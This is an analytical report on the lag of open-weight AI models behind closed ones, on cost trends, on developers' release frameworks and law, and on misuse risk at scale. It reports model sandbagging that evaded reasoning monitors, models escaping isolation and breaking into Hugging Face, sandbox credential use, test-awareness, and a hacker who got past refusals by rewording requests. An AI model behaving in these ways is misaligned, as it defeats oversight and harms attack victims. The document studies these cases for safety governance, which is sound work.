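Kimi K3's 90% interval runs from 154.7 to 159.7, and each end gives a different answer. GPT-5.2 Pro had passed the lower figure on 11 December 2025, which makes the lag 217 days. No model passed the upper figure until GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, which makes it 84. The same calculation for other open-weight models in Epoch AI's table gives:

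| Open-weight model | Release | ECI | First closed model at that level | Lag in days | Range from the model's interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 | o1 | 34 | 34 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 146.1 | o3 | 204 | 149 to 220 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April 2026 | 149.2 | GPT-5 | 260 | 157 to 318 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 210 | 187 to 252 |
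| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 133 | 84 to 217 |

The lag changes in jumps because the best closed-model score rises in jumps. If Kimi K3 had scored 1.3 points higher, its lag would have been 84 days instead of 133. DeepSeek-R1's lag range is a single value only because o1 was the first closed model to pass each score in R1's score interval. The ranges also leave out the uncertainty in the closed models' scores.

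Release dates add a smaller uncertainty. Kimi K3's parameters were due by 27 July, 11 days after people could first use the model through Moonshot, so the lag until the model could be downloaded could have been as long as 144 days. Sources also disagree on when GLM-5.2 was released. CAISI and Epoch give 16 June, Interconnects gives 22 June, and *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* puts the release one day after the US order on Fable 5, which would make it 13 June.

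### Averages, and the rule behind them

The lag also depends on the day it is measured. On 15 July the best open-weight model was probably still GLM-5.2, which matched a level first reached in November, so open models were 239 days behind. Kimi K3 cut the lag to 133 days overnight, after which it began to grow again by a day every day. Epoch AI therefore calculates the lag for each day and takes the average. From January to late May 2026, the average was four months, or 8 ECI points.

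That four-month figure depends on a generous rule. Epoch counts an open model as having caught up with a closed one unless the closed model is significantly better, so the open model only has to score higher in 5% of resampled fits. If the open model must instead have the higher central score, the average lag rises to six months. Kimi K3 is only 1.2 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro, so it would very probably pass the generous test, and its lag would then be 84 days or less.

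Epoch AI put the average gap between open and closed models at three months in October 2025, so the gap has widened slightly since then. It separately estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The two comparisons overlap but differ, because some Chinese models are closed and some American models are open.

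Epoch thinks its method may understate the open-weight lag. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more closely to the public tests. The index also leaves out closed models without enough public scores. It omitted Claude Mythos Preview, so Epoch's figures put the closed frontier lower than it was that spring.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

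CAISI, which appears as CAISSI on the newest pages of its parent agency, NIST, gives a useful check because some of its tests are not public. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. By DeepSeek's own figures the model was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were some two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The gap to Opus 4.6 was much wider on the two tests that developers could not have seen in full:

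| Test | Availability | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | Public | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | Private | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Semi-private | 63% | 46% |

This pattern fits the suspicion that developers train their models to do well on public tests, though DeepSeek's model may be weaker at the skills the other two measure. CAISI uses a simpler version of the ECI formula to combine its results, with the same slope for every task. On its scale, a model that leads another by 200 points has three times the odds of solving a task. Opus 4.6 scores 999 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 800.

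CAISI's finding that a Chinese model lags deserves some scrutiny, because CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China over AI. But CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score to rule out errors in its set-up. Epoch's table also supports the finding, with a lag of 260 days (about eight and a half months) for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5 as the comparable model.

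For GLM-5.2, the answer depends much more on who measured it:

| Measure | Closed model at a similar level | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 103 |
| CAISI, cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.6 | 131 |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 187 |
| ECI | Gemini 3 Pro | 210 |

The first row comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), which applied the same kind of calculation to Artificial Analysis' index. The last two rows nearly agree because GPT-5.2 is only 1.3 points above GLM-5.2 on the ECI. The choice of index also affects the measured lag for older capability levels. datamager, a blogger who built an index from Artificial Analysis' data, found that open models reached GPT-5's level in January 2026, after about five months. On Epoch's figures, GLM-5.1 was the first open model to reach that level, in April, after eight months.

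### Newer releases and the lag in cybersecurity

Kimi K3 looks closer to the frontier on a general index than in cybersecurity. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, ahead of GLM-5.2 at step 11 but well behind the leading US models at 28.5. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. On 41 ExploitBench tasks, it never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, while the leading models did so on 20 tasks on average. The testers switched off the US models' safeguards, so these figures compare what the models can do rather than what the public versions will do.

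Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back its parameters for two weeks to work on safety, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, ranks it first among open-weight models on a cybersecurity version of Epoch's ECI, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI and Epoch use different tests, so their estimates don't show that the gap widened again with GLM-5.3.

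Anthropic's researchers describe a slightly faster spread. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) treat GLM-5.3 as having the ability they had announced with Mythos Preview, which is to build complete, working attacks without help. Anyone could download GLM-5.3 less than five months after that announcement. Six to seven months before 14 August, however, is January or February, when Mythos Preview was not yet public. Both accounts can be right, because a model may gain the same kind of ability as Mythos Preview without being as good at it.

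How far open models trail depends on the skill. They are about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

### The falling price of a fixed level

Access to a given level of capability also widens when it gets cheaper, even if nobody releases model parameters. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. The price halves about every four months at the slowest rate and about every five weeks at the fastest. Conffab gives a similar range for a 2026 analysis, a fall by a factor of 10 to 100 within six to 18 months.

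At list prices, a job with ten million input tokens and two million output tokens cost $200 on Claude Fable 5 in June and $40 on Gemini 4 Argon by mid-October, although Argon matched Fable 5's stronger successor on the ECI. The price of Fable 5's level of capability had therefore fallen fivefold in 18 weeks. At that rate it would fall about 100-fold in a year, which is within Epoch's range, though two models are weak evidence of a trend.

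List prices can mislead, though. The ten-million-token job would cost about $24 on DeepSeek V4 Pro and $16.50 on GPT-5.4 mini, a US model of similar ability. Yet when CAISI compared the cost of tasks that both models had solved, DeepSeek was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks. Across all seven, it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. A tracker should therefore compare the cost of completed tasks.

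Total spending can rise while the price of a fixed level of capability falls. Conffab attributes the rise to larger models, longer reasoning and the many turns agents take. The savings go mainly to people content with last year's capability, including most users of free plans. If a developer will spend ten cents a week on each free user, it can afford to give each one a one-dollar task every ten weeks. After a tenfold fall in price, it can afford the same task every week. Hundreds of millions of people could gain a capability this way without a release announcement or any change in the weekly user count.

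## How a developer decides on release and what it must report

A price cut can give millions more people access to a capability, but developers' formal safety reviews mainly cover new models. Before release, a developer tests what the model can do and compares the results with capability thresholds it set in advance. If the model has reached one, the developer tests the safeguards planned for its intended users. Staff then document the remaining risk, and senior managers decide whether to accept it. After release, the developer looks for misuse and new evidence, and may revise its judgment.

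Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main safety policy, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions.

### Comparing a model with a threshold

A threshold is a description in words, so the developer has to decide which test scores would suggest that a model fits it. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for example, is the ability to give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI asks the model questions about laboratory work and sets a warning level for each test from experts' answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives these results:

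| Test | Warning level | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

The last column adjusts for refusals, because a model that refuses to answer may still know the answer. Astra passed two warning levels outright and a third only after this adjustment. OpenAI treated it as High, but suspects that two of the tests are now too easy to be useful. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that a low score on such tests can help rule out a dangerous ability, but a high score does not prove that a model has it. OpenAI has therefore sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out.

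Ruling out a dangerous capability is harder if a model can deliberately do badly on tests. OpenAI told Astra to get questions about dangerous knowledge wrong and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so the test does not show that it would do this unprompted. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably.

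### What triggers a new assessment

Anthropic regularly publishes a Risk Report on its models. When it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those covered in the last report, its policy requires it to explain publicly how the new model changes the report's analysis. Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos Preview in April, although it was releasing the model to only a small group of organisations. Anthropic states that the policy's requirements were not the reason it decided against making the model generally available.

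The safeguards OpenAI requires depend on a model's capability and whether it is being developed or deployed. A model at the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model at the next threshold, "Critical", also needs them during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a risk assessment when a new frontier model is first deployed externally. Later versions of that model need another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. If a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels, the company reviews the case for its safety before an external launch. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it also reviews the case before large-scale internal use.

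All three policies focus mainly on capability. A wider audience can affect which safeguards a model needs, but a tenfold rise in users would not automatically trigger a new assessment. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet its legal duties, comes closest to such a trigger. It lists changes in a model's use that materially increase risk among the reasons to update a report, but OpenAI must first notice the change and judge it material.

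### GPT-6 Astra and the "Critical" rating

A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many real-world critical systems that have been hardened (given extra defences against attack) and build working exploits for them without human help. A model also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

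OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out this level for Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It slowed the model's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September, and OpenAI released the model two days later.

The rating required OpenAI to guard against malicious users and harmful actions by the model. OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of Astra, restricted access to them and monitored all work in which the model used tools. It also introduced alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Staff could not use Astra until it had passed these tests, and OpenAI limited its use at first even after that.

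Much of the evidence for the rating came from OpenAI's experts. They gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system, then supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours it had built an attack that broke out of the browser's protections, but the experts found that the test version lacked some of the usual defences. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

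Irregular, an outside security company, got weaker results than OpenAI on hardened systems. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did not break into any fully hardened target. OpenAI had let Astra run up to 64 helper agents at a very high effort setting, which may explain part of the difference. OpenAI still chose the more serious rating, which is some evidence that developers don't always grade themselves leniently. However, the rating delayed the release by several weeks rather than preventing it.

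Other outsiders tested particular safeguards. Four private companies looked for ways around them and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak. SecureBio, a non-profit, found that the model with its safeguards refused 83% of the biology requests it should refuse, up from 66% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The protected model also allowed 95% of harmless requests, down from 99%. The final decision remained with OpenAI's leadership.

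OpenAI made the safeguards depend on the user. Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a working demonstration of an exploit under the standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a trusted-access setting for defenders. Under Daybreak Blue, it still fully completed only 3.5% of a wider set of advanced cybersecurity requests. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, and Daybreak Blue was to follow. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards might also block legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

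Releasing Astra also meant accepting weaker monitoring in exchange for better behaviour. OpenAI built tests in which a model faced a very hard hacking task and could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of one set of tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists Astra's reduced monitorability among the main findings. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra followed instructions about what to write in its reasoning 93% of the time, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had too little time to test how well monitors worked when Astra acted as an agent, and made no claim about Astra's overall monitorability.

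Monitors that could also see the model's actions did much better. When OpenAI told Astra to carry out the forbidden attack, such a monitor caught every successful attempt. OpenAI's case for release therefore depends heavily on monitoring the model's actions, and on the model behaving as well in ordinary use as it did in tests. Six days after the release, OpenAI added to the system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

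### Separate reviews for staff and the public

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) summarises the main protections:

| Stage | Where the model works | Main protections |
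|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated systems without internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff's everyday work, with access to the internet, Slack and OpenAI's code | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Products for the public and organisations | Alignment, classifiers and investigations afterwards |

The risk changes greatly when a model moves from research to staff use, because it can then affect the systems OpenAI uses to build and run its products. Before allowing staff use, OpenAI tests whether the model evades security limits and replays records of past coding work to see how it would behave. OpenAI also gives the model the same classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons as the public version. Before public release, OpenAI re-examines the alerts from staff use and has outsiders test its most capable models.

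A review before public release comes too late for some risks. In July, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models escaped their isolation and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so a pre-release review would not have covered it.

OpenAI then tightened its isolation, but on 20 September another research model found a gap and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, yet OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job. A central control system can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That excludes the time people take to decide to give the order, and in September nearly all the delay came after the investigation had begun.

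OpenAI also wants to base such decisions on safety cases. A safety case uses evidence to argue that a particular use is safe enough, whereas a system card mainly reports test results. A safety case for Astra's public version might claim that ordinary users cannot get working exploits from it. It would then have to show that the refusals and classifiers work together, that the testers tried hard enough to defeat them, and that OpenAI would notice a new jailbreak in time. If a new discovery undermined part of the argument, a reader could see which part.

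OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes writing structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities can emerge at each level of capability, which makes a rigorous argument harder to maintain than in aviation or nuclear power. By the end of September, OpenAI had published early guidelines but was still working on a framework to turn them into rules.

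### Anthropic's "low" rating for Mythos 5.2

In November Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low, Help Net Security reported. Anthropic based the rating partly on a test in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to limit what a model can reach. Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5.

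The improvement over Mythos 5 is far too large to dismiss as noise in the test. But compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic said made its behaviour in real use harder to predict. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported that, in one of its tests, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Some of the fall from 39% to 3.1% could therefore come from better recognition of tests.

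In April, Anthropic called the risk from misalignment in Mythos Preview "very low", but higher than for earlier models. The later change to "low" may reflect a higher risk or just a different scope. Readers can use a rating in words to follow a trend only if its definition stays the same from one model to the next.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. According to TensorFeed, it covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. In the European Union, developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

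| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Due at release | Due later |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Public report on a new or substantially modified frontier model | Serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force; the Commission has had powers to enforce the duties since August 2026 | Safety report to the EU's AI Office | Updated report if the grounds for accepting the risk weaken; serious incident reports |
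| New York RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Not yet applicable | Safety incidents within 72 hours, once in force |

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are not public. The law does not require an official's approval before release. The voluntary federal review that began in June is separate.

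Under its plan for meeting the European duties, OpenAI will update its report if further training materially changes a model's capabilities, if new uses or connections to its systems materially increase the risk, or if a serious incident occurs. Moving a model from a paid plan to a free one would require an update only if the move undermined the reasons for accepting the risk.

OpenAI will also check every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, unless it plans to release a more capable model within a month. Since OpenAI has replaced its flagship about every eight weeks in 2026, most flagships will be replaced before their first six-month check. New releases and incidents will prompt far more reports than these checks.

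The framework mainly covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally. It also covers some internal models, but only for the risk that they evade human oversight. The framework's highest cybersecurity tier has the same two conditions as the Critical threshold, so a model like Astra is in the top tier under both policies.

### The criticisms and the developers' answers

Critics object that developers evaluate their own models, and OpenAI has responded by bringing in more outside evaluators. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The arrangements include rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report showed that such access has limits.

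OpenAI also supports mandatory national safety rules and two California bills on independent assessments and standards for AI auditors. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions that can test models before deployment. Until such rules exist, a developer can choose its assessors and decide how much they see.

Critics also object that thresholds and the consequences of crossing them change as models approach them. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, rated models after taking safeguards into account and barred further development of any model still rated Critical. The current one rates the ability itself and permits development and release of a model rated Critical if its safeguards are good enough. Astra might have scored lower on the old scale because of its safeguards, so its release does not prove that OpenAI relaxed the rule. But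 by September 2026, a Critical rating no longer meant that development had to stop.

Two weeks before Astra's release, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its rules because they had become outdated. Developers can fairly reply that nobody could have written good rules for these models in 2023. OpenAI promises to publish material changes to its governance framework, with reasons, within 30 days. Outsiders can then see what changed, but only after the company has made the decision.

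Developers also tend to publish system cards on the day of release, when outsiders can no longer influence the decision. OpenAI did this with Astra, although it had published a shorter account two days earlier. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected some of Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had set up the test wrongly. Outside reviewers might have caught the error before the public began using the model if they had seen an earlier draft. Anthropic, by contrast, published its card for Mythos Preview two months before the public got a model of that class, because it chose to report on a model it was not releasing generally.

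Companies disclose much less about models they haven't released. OpenAI now lets any employee propose an incident for disclosure, and its Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreement. Anthropic discussed an unreleased model in its August risk report. These practices reveal more than system cards published with a release would, but the companies still decide how much detail to publish.

On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and internal tests had shown that these were hard to contain or control. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

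OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The break-in at Hugging Face supports Anthropic's point because the main model involved had no public users. "Many employees" is a vague measure of opinion, but these employees may have seen test results that outsiders have not. If the companies keep more of their strongest models internal, reports tied to public release will cover a shrinking share of the most capable models. Outsiders would then depend more on incident reports, embedded assessors and the summaries California receives in private.

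## How wider access changes the risk

A model that stays inside a company has few people who could misuse it, while a public one may have hundreds of millions. The risk does not simply rise in proportion, because it also depends on who the new users are and what they could already do without the model. A simple account of the expected harm from misuse has five terms:

expected net harm = N × m × Δp × H − B

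N is the number of users, and m is the share who would try to do serious harm with the model in a given year. Δp is how much the model raises such a person's chance of success above what it would be with the tools they already have. H is the average harm from one success, and B is the harm that defenders prevent by using the same model.

The numbers in this example are invented, and B is left out:

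| | Vetted pilot, no safeguards | Public release, no safeguards | Public release with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users (N) | 10,000 | 100 million | 100 million |
| Share who misuse it (m) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Added chance of success (Δp) | 5% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Expected extra successes | 0.005 | 500 | 50 |
| Expected harm at $1 million each | $5,000 | $500 million | $50 million |

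Without safeguards, making the audience 10,000 times larger multiplies the expected harm by 100,000, because the pilot's checks had kept out most of the people likely to misuse the model. Safeguards that block 90% of the added help would reduce the expected harm to $50 million. The public release would then be worthwhile if it helped defenders prevent more than 50 attacks of the same size.

A good free alternative lowers Δp just as a safeguard does. If a misuser would succeed 5% of the time with the flagship and 4.5% of the time with a free model, the flagship adds only half a percentage point. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker often gave only vague instructions, and Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote the attack code and collected the data. Uren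 argues that by June 2026 the same person could have done this with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model. If so, the danger Opus 4.5 added had fallen close to zero in about seven months, although the model had not changed.

### Which terms grow with access

| Term | Effect of wider access | Effect of greater capability | How well known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Rises | Rises if the model attracts more people | Well, by the developer |
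| Share who misuse it | Probably rises when vetting ends | May rise as attacks become easier | Poorly |
| Added chance of success | Rises if users share ways round the safeguards | Rises until free models catch up | Partly, from tests |
| Harm per success | Little direct effect | Can rise | Poorly, especially for disasters |
| Benefit to defenders | Rises | Rises | Poorly, since prevented attacks leave few records |

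The terms also affect one another. Suppose each user has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a serious jailbreak and publishing it. The chance that somebody does is about 1% with 10,000 users, and almost certain with ten million. Once the jailbreak is published, the added chance of success rises for every misuser. But attackers who all use the same model may find the same weak targets, so the thousandth attacker probably adds less harm than the first.

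An average can hide the difference between frequent small harms and rare large ones. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a $50 billion disaster has the same expected cost as 50 attacks that cost $1 million each. A developer can learn from the small attacks as they happen and improve its safeguards, but it may get no warning before the disaster.

### What a pilot without incidents can rule out

Developers often cite a successful pilot as evidence that a model is ready for more people. If each session independently has a probability p of causing an incident, the chance of seeing none in n sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

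(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

| Sessions without an incident | Highest compatible rate | Incidents in a billion sessions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 10 million | 3 in 10 million | 300 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The 30,000 is an upper limit, and the true rate could be zero, but the pilot alone is not enough to rule it out. A billion sessions is less than a week of use for ChatGPT, which has 1.2 billion weekly users.

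The calculation also assumes that the developer notices every incident. If it notices only half, the limit doubles to 6 in 100,000. Sessions may not be independent. If all 100,000 came from 50 organisations and a failure depends on how an organisation has set up its systems, the pilot is closer to 50 observations than to 100,000. Almost 6% of organisations could then have the problem even if the pilot recorded no incidents.

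Opening a hosted model in steps limits the damage. If the true rate is 3 incidents per 100,000 sessions, the next million sessions should produce about 30 incidents, and a developer that spots them can stop the rollout long before there are 30,000. This works only if incidents are detected quickly and the first few are tolerable.

### Why vetted users reveal little about hostile ones

Attackers look for the failures in a model that ordinary users come across by accident. Suppose one in 10,000 wordings of a forbidden request gets past the safeguards. A user who asks once will almost certainly be refused. An attacker who uses a program to try 30,000 wordings has a 95% chance of finding one that works, and can then reuse it. The failure rate in a pilot is therefore a poor guide to how often an attacker will succeed.

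Vetted users also have jobs and contracts to lose, and their employers know who they are. The hacker in Uren's account had no such constraints. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. The hacker had presented the work as an authorised security test, and when a model objected, milder wording was enough to get past the objection.

Uren does not conclude that the safeguards were simply too weak. A genuine security tester would send much the same requests as an attacker, so a model cannot tell the two apart without knowing who is asking and whether the target has agreed. Testing by people paid to imitate attackers provides better evidence than a pilot, but these testers have limited time. For example, they found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5, but Amazon's researchers soon found a narrower way past its safeguards.

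### Safeguards for a larger audience

A developer with 50 partners can telephone one of them when it sees strange activity. This isn't possible with 100 million users, so the developer depends more on identity checks, monitoring, stored records and the ability to cut off access. These safeguards support one another. For example, banning a user achieves little if they can open a new account in a minute, and identity checks make that harder.

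Identity checks do not show who is using an account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reports that some misuse involved credentials stolen from business customers. People can also get access through illegal resellers, in which case the developer sees only the reseller's account. A vetted group can therefore contain hostile users even if every organisation in it is honest.

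Monitoring also gets harder with scale. Suppose one session in 100,000 is malicious, and a monitor catches 99% of those but wrongly flags one harmless session in 1,000. In a billion sessions, it would catch 9,900 of the 10,000 malicious ones and raise about a million false alarms. About 1% of its flags would be correct. Checking every flag would take about 84,000 hours at five minutes each. A pilot of 100,000 sessions would produce about a hundred flags, which one person could check in a day or two.

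Checking requests one at a time may also become less useful. Anthropic analysed misuse of its models and found that people no longer need great technical skill to carry out every stage of a cyberattack. The most dangerous users asked about different techniques from other users, but Anthropic expects this difference to fade as more attackers use AI for the same techniques. It thinks the software that attackers build around a model will then be a better sign of how dangerous a user is. A monitor is more likely to recognise such software from a pattern of activity than from one request.

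### Records against privacy

Anthropic needs records to see such patterns. An attacker can split a job between several sessions and accounts so that each part looks harmless, and Anthropic cannot connect the parts if it deletes each exchange immediately. For this reason, Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention rule with Fable 5. The rule affected organisations that had arranged for Anthropic to store nothing. Consumers saw no change because Anthropic already stored their data, according to its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*.

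Many of these organisations understood the reason for the rule but found it hard to accept, particularly those in regulated industries. A company that lets a new supplier hold sensitive data may have to notify its own customers and change their contracts. Rules also restrict who may read some information, such as privileged legal documents and drug safety reports, and an Anthropic employee checking for false alarms might not be allowed to see it.

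On 1 September Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers can keep the records in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems examine a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyber or biological weapons or the use of stolen credentials. They send any flags to the customer, whose staff decide what to do, and no Anthropic employee has to read the material. The Stack, a technology news site, suggested that businesses put off by the June rule might want to try Fable 5.1 under the new one. It also reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August.

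The compromise protects a bank well against a thief who has stolen an employee's password, because the bank wants to catch the thief. It is weaker against a company that sets out to misuse the model, or whose security staff are involved, because that company would receive the warnings about itself. If each company holds its own records, an attack spread over several companies may also be harder to piece together, though this depends on what Anthropic's systems can combine.

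Anthropic also let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no data retention until the new system was ready. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported the system's public beta on 25 November. Anthropic therefore went roughly 12 weeks without records that it had called necessary for detecting the most sophisticated misuse. That may have been reasonable for large, identifiable businesses, but it suggests that commercial pressure can determine how strict a safeguard is.

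More than 100 customers helped with the design, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that these were large buyers who chose to take part, so their views may not represent the market. A small clinic may have equally strict duties to its patients but no security team to review flags.

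### What a developer can take back

A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or its cloud partners control, so the developer can close an account, block a function, add a classifier or withdraw the model altogether, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The developer cannot recover attack code that the model has already written, but it can stop the model from writing more.

None of this works for open weights once people have copied them. A developer can publish a safer version, but attackers can keep the old one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes safeguards that change the model from those that operate outside it. For example, a developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data or train a model to forget it. These changes stay in the downloaded copy, whereas classifiers and user monitoring work only if whoever runs the model chooses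 to use them. Refusals also stay in the copy, but Uren considers them ineffective and easy to remove in open-weight models.

Services that host open-weight models could check their customers and watch for misuse. OpenAI wants governments to set security requirements for these services as well as for developers. Attackers could still avoid these controls by running the model on their own machines. Open weights also have a privacy advantage, since a hospital that runs a model itself doesn't need to send its records to anyone.

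Withdrawing attack software has achieved little. ARTEX is an open-source framework that uses language models to test networks for weaknesses. Attackers were misusing it within weeks of its release in July, and it disappeared from GitHub, the main code-sharing site, on 8 October. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) relays a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, about 90% of which first appeared after the withdrawal. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers rather than attackers, but the withdrawal clearly did not stop people from installing the software. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that the company behind a similar tool, CyberStrikeAI, discontinued it after attackers used it, but independent copies stayed online.

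ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI are scaffolds, not models, but people can copy released model weights just as freely, so a developer cannot undo a release. If it delays one by mistake, it can still publish the weights later. It therefore needs stronger evidence before releasing weights than before opening a hosted model to the same number of people.

### What agencies saw in late 2026

*UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that companies were finding and fixing software flaws far faster than before. The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had received more than a thousand fixes in a month. Officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expected many more attacks, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws.

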